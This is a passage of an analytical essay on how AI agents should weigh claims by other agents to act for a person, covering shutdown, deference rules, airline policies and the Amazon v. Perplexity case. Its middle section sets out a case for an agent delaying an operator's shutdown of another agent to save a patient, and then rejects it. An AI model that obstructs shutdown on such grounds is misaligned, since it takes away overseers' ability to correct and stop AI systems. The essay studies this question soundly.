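- **Handover:** it passes urgent tasks to a human or to another agent with authority to finish them.

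None of these obstructs the people who may lawfully stop the proxy. Those people usually include its user and operator, and sometimes a court. They may know something the relying agent doesn't, for instance that the proxy has been sending its user's passwords to a stranger.

Giving notice and saving work can obstruct the shutdown if the relying agent isn't careful. It should save the person's records but not the proxy's weights or keys, which someone could use to restart the proxy elsewhere. It also shouldn't delay the shutdown until the handover is complete, because a proxy could keep reporting one more unfinished task.

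The argument would also protect far too many agents. If having a user were enough to prevent a shutdown, an adversary could buy that protection for $10, the amount the reseller paid Dana.

### An urgent medicine order

The opposing view is strongest when the person cannot appoint a replacement in time. Suppose Ruth takes a drug she can't safely stop and will run out tomorrow morning. Her agent has to confirm the next order by five o'clock, but she is on a flight until midnight. At four, the operator starts shutting down every copy of the agent because of a security flaw. Another agent on the same system could delay the shutdown by an hour.

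A defender of the delay can say that the third step holds here, because Ruth really will lose the option to order her medicine. A missed dose could injure her permanently, while an hour's delay may do the operator very little harm. Even if only one such plea in a hundred were true, the chance of preventing a serious injury could justify the delay. Most people would forgive a bystander who broke a minor rule to get a patient her medicine, and an agent designed to be considerate should arguably act as the bystander did.

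This is a serious argument, but the relying agent can usually help Ruth without obstructing the shutdown. It can tell the operator who ordered the shutdown that a patient's order is due at five. It can also alert the pharmacy, which can check Ruth's prescription in its own records without trusting either agent. The security flaw may also be the greater danger. If an attacker is changing the doses the agent orders, delaying the shutdown by an hour puts Ruth and every other user at risk.

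These alternatives also reduce how many false claims a relying agent can tolerate believing. In the key illustration, the agent could tolerate 89 false claimants for every genuine one. Suppose the stakes are the same, but notice and handover already save 95% of the genuine patients. Delaying the shutdown then saves only another 4.5 points per genuine claimant on average, instead of 90, so the agent can tolerate only three false claimants for every genuine one. It can tolerate fewer still if the delay does more than 1 point of harm, as it would when there is a good reason for the shutdown.

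Notice and handover will sometimes fail. An automatic process might shut down the agent that orders a patient's medicine at night, when the pharmacy is closed and nobody answers the operator's phone. A relying agent that never obstructs a shutdown would then let a real patient go without her medicine. Never obstructing a shutdown is still the better rule, because an adversary can tell the same story, and more adversaries would tell it if it worked. But operators should plan for such cases. An agent that orders medicine should have a human deputy, and its operator could let other agents request a short extension, which would not be obstruction because the operator chose to offer it.

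### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else it deals with. An agent on the other side of a negotiation is not a principal. Claude should be courteous to such an agent if the agent is courteous too, but it need not follow the agent's instructions and may treat the agent with suspicion once the agent shows ill intent.

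Under the constitution, Claude should also care about the wellbeing of humans who are not its principals, without representing their interests in a negotiation. If Claude were Omar's agent, it could take Priya's needs into account while still acting for Omar.

The constitution tells Claude not to undermine a principal's ability to correct or shut down its AI systems, and not to help other AIs behave unsafely. It generally ranks this kind of safety above Claude's other ethical judgments, so a proxy's appeal to its user's needs would not normally justify obstructing correction or shutdown. The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. For a proxy claim, this means considering how many false claimants would send the same message for each genuine one.

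The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives text from tools, files and web pages no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in it as information. Messages from other agents often arrive as such text. The Model Spec also forbids a model to adopt goals of its own, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown, which would rule out the argument above if the proxy were an OpenAI model.

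These rules protect well against a stranger's orders, but an agent that treats "my user will miss her surgery" as information still has to decide whether to believe it and how much to give up in response.

### Rules of deference

A relying agent could use several rules to decide what to give up, and each stops different false claims:

| Rule | False claims it defeats | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
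| Confirm with the person through an independent channel | Fabricated, unauthorised, overextended and expired | Time, interruptions, and help for people nobody can reach |
| Grant cheap, reversible favours to anyone | None, but each one does little damage | A small amount per claim, which can add up |
| Require proof for costly favours | Fabricated and unauthorised, and also overextended and expired if the proof is precise and current | Help for genuine people who have no credentials |
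| Cap each verified person's total weight | Multiplied, and it limits what inflated claims can win | Some help for people with unusually great needs, and some privacy |
| Require a refundable deposit | Any that somebody later discovers | Help for people who can't afford the deposit |
| Let protection expire | Expired and overextended, and it limits the damage from the rest | Repeated requests from people with lasting needs |

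An independent channel is one that the proxy did not supply. For example, Omar's agent could contact Priya through her identity provider instead of using a phone number from the proxy, since a false proxy would give it an accomplice's number. Asking Priya would also reveal whether her assistant had exaggerated without her knowledge, but it would not help if she wanted to exaggerate too.

Confirming a claim is worthwhile before giving up first use, but not before returning the key. If half of all claims are false, checking before returning the key saves an average of half a point per claim, and even a one-step check loses the agent more than that. An agent with a caring coefficient of 1 never gains by letting someone else go first. An agent with a coefficient of 2 gains 16 points and loses 8 when it yields to a genuine claimant, and just loses 8 when the claim is false. If it lets every claimant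 go first, it breaks even on average. If it confirms each claim and yields only to genuine claimants, it gains an average of 4 points per claim, minus the points lost by checking.

It may be best for the agent to grant a small favour without requiring any claim. If the agent always puts the key back, nobody has to invent a person to get it. As before, this is worthwhile if someone who really needs the key comes for it more than once in every 90 times. The favour is also easy to reverse, because the agent can collect the key again if nobody uses it. However, if every claimant wants a separate favour, the agent can lose a thousand points to a thousand accounts, so it needs to limit the total it gives away.

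Someone without credentials is much better off if the agent requires proof only for first use. Going second takes 8 points from that person, and losing the key altogether would take another 90.

Letting someone go first also carries a risk not counted in the 8 points. In Alamdari and colleagues' experiment, the second agent always brings the key back, but a dishonest proxy could leave with it. If the first agent then did as badly as the second does without the key, its reward would fall from −33 to −123, a further loss of 90. A deposit of 90 would cover this loss, and the agent could easily tell whether to refund it.

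Lies about a person are much harder to discover, so the deposit has to be larger relative to what the liar gains. If lying gains a proxy 8 points and the victim discovers one lie in ten, the deposit has to exceed 80. An honest claimant gets the deposit back, but she can't make it unless she has more than 80 points to spare. Unlike tracing, a deposit doesn't require anyone to find the liar afterwards, because the relying agent, or someone it trusts, already holds the deposit.

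If the agent caps each person's weight at 1, nobody can win first use, no matter how many accounts they open or how much they say is at stake. If the cap is 2, a claimant wins first use only if the claim is more likely than not to be true.

A cap that lasts for a month would also discourage exaggeration. If Priya has 10 points of priority for the month and spends 8 on a holiday room, she has only 2 left for any urgent clinic appointment. This gives her a reason to save her points for what matters most to her. But relying agents would have to share records of what she had spent, and someone with a chronic illness might run out through no fault of their own.

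A time limit on a promise matters most when a false proxy gets the promise and never uses it. The first agent loses a point for each step it waits, so a limit of 8 steps keeps its loss to at most 8 points, while without a limit it could lose far more. Priya's request that Omar's agent leave the room open until six already includes a time limit. The agent should check for fresh evidence before each extension, so that repeated extensions don't undo the limit.

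### When refusal does more harm

Caution does harm when it turns away people with genuine needs. To see how much, suppose 100 proxies each want the key, on separate occasions. Fifty are false and have no proof. Of the fifty genuine ones, forty have proof and ten don't. Suppose also that everyone who borrows the key brings it back. The table shows how much worse off the first agent is than if it had left with the key, and how much worse off the genuine claimants are than if they had gone first.

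| Policy | Cost to the first agent | Loss to genuine claimants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the key | 0 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Let everyone go first | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Let those with proof go first and refuse the key to the rest | 360 | 980 | 1,340 |
| Let those with proof go first and return the key for the rest | 420 | 80 | 500 |
| Return the key for everyone but let nobody go first | 100 | 400 | 500 |

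Requiring proof for everything does more harm in this example than believing everyone, because the ten genuine people without proof lose 98 points each. The two best policies both return the key for everyone. They tie because going first only moves 8 points from one party to the other.

With more than 890 false claimants, or about 18 for every genuine one, requiring proof for everything becomes better than returning the key to people without proof. A strict policy therefore makes sense when false claims are very common, or when the people turned away can easily get what they need elsewhere.

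Airlines are now choosing between strict and permissive policies of this kind, although they sell tickets rather than do favours. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines barred AI agents from its website and app unless they have its written permission. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that the rule applies even if a person supervises the agent, and that United had not yet approved any outside agent.

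United's stated reasons concern safety and regulation. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports the airline's warning that sharing login details with an assistant can expose personal information and lead to unintended purchases. United also says that a person must confirm at check-in that their bags contain nothing prohibited. The airline may also have a commercial motive. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "I don't want to create another middleman," and the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that United wants to avoid another powerful intermediary and the cost of answering large numbers of automated searches.

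Most customers lose little, perhaps ten minutes, if United refuses their agent at the start, since they can still book for themselves or through services such as Kayak and Google Flights. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that the revised contract allows United to cancel, without notice, bookings made by agents, although it will honour those made before 11 November. A traveller who discovers a cancellation at the airport could lose the whole trip. United could avoid much of this harm by giving notice, without letting any more agents in.

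United exempts assistive technology, which should protect many people who cannot use its site unaided. But Search Engine Journal notes that agent features built into a browser are not exempt. It is unclear whether a blind traveller who relies on such a feature to fill in forms would be exempt.

Delta Air Lines lets agents book through customers' logged-in accounts and holds the customers responsible for what the agents do, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, called the approach "nuanced" in an interview reported by Shaikh in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*. Using his interviewer, Lisa, as an example, he said, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is." He said Delta would allow only what it knows she wants, such as checking in for a flight, a task United says requires a human.

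Delta's policy doesn't shut out genuine customers, and it gives them a reason to choose their agents carefully. But a customer may have to pay for something she never wanted. Biometric Update describes a hypothetical traveller, Sarah, whose household assistant spends 120,000 of her air miles one night without her permission. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or someone may have hijacked her account, and the airline cannot tell which. The example comes from a webinar by Indicio, a company that sells identity credentials as the solution. A relying agent such as Omar's would also struggle to copy Delta's approach, because Priya has no account with it and has not agreed to pay for her assistant's mistakes.

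Southwest Airlines uses a compromise similar to the rules above. According to Travel Noire, customers can search for and compare flights in ChatGPT, but they complete the purchase on Southwest's website. This lets the agent use the harmless, low-stakes part of the service while the customer confirms any spending.

Bandara and colleagues also want something between open access and a complete ban. Websites would limit how quickly agents can make requests and publish a file, agents.txt, stating what different kinds of agents may do. If sites applied the limit per person, as AgentKit lets them do, this would address the cost of automated searches while still letting a customer's assistant in.

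So far, these agents have probably done little harm, and so has refusing them. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween. AI agents placed only 500 of its food orders and booked four of its rides. United has detected relatively few bookings by agents, and Bastian called Delta's volumes "quite modest".

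### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A court case in California may help decide whether a business can refuse a customer's agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store. Perplexity did not have the assistant identify itself to the site as an AI agent, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from the store under state and federal computer hacking laws.

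On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned that order. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, this was the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that federal hacking law punishes a person who enters a computer without permission, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's computer and send back instructions, but never connect to Amazon's servers. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon.

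This reasoning has something in common with derivative standing, because the court focused on the person using the software rather than on the software itself. Smith wrote that a ban would impair consumer choice, and that Amazon's interpretation could even expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. The court found only weak evidence for Amazon's claims that the assistant would drive away customers or create security risks.

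But the court's ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws, on the facts presented. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and Smith noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. The ruling therefore gives agents no right of entry and would not prevent a relying agent from turning away a proxy, even one that really acts for a person.

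Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, on the grounds that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have agreed to. As Search Engine Journal points out, those conditions bind the shopper rather than Meta, so the person the agent represents breaks them.

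At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that Amazon might have a viable claim over the actions of Perplexity's own employees (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Eslinger reported on 1 December that the judge had since dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case is undecided, but if Amazon wins on its terms of service, a shopper could send an agent to the store without anyone breaking the hacking laws, and Amazon could still refuse to serve it.
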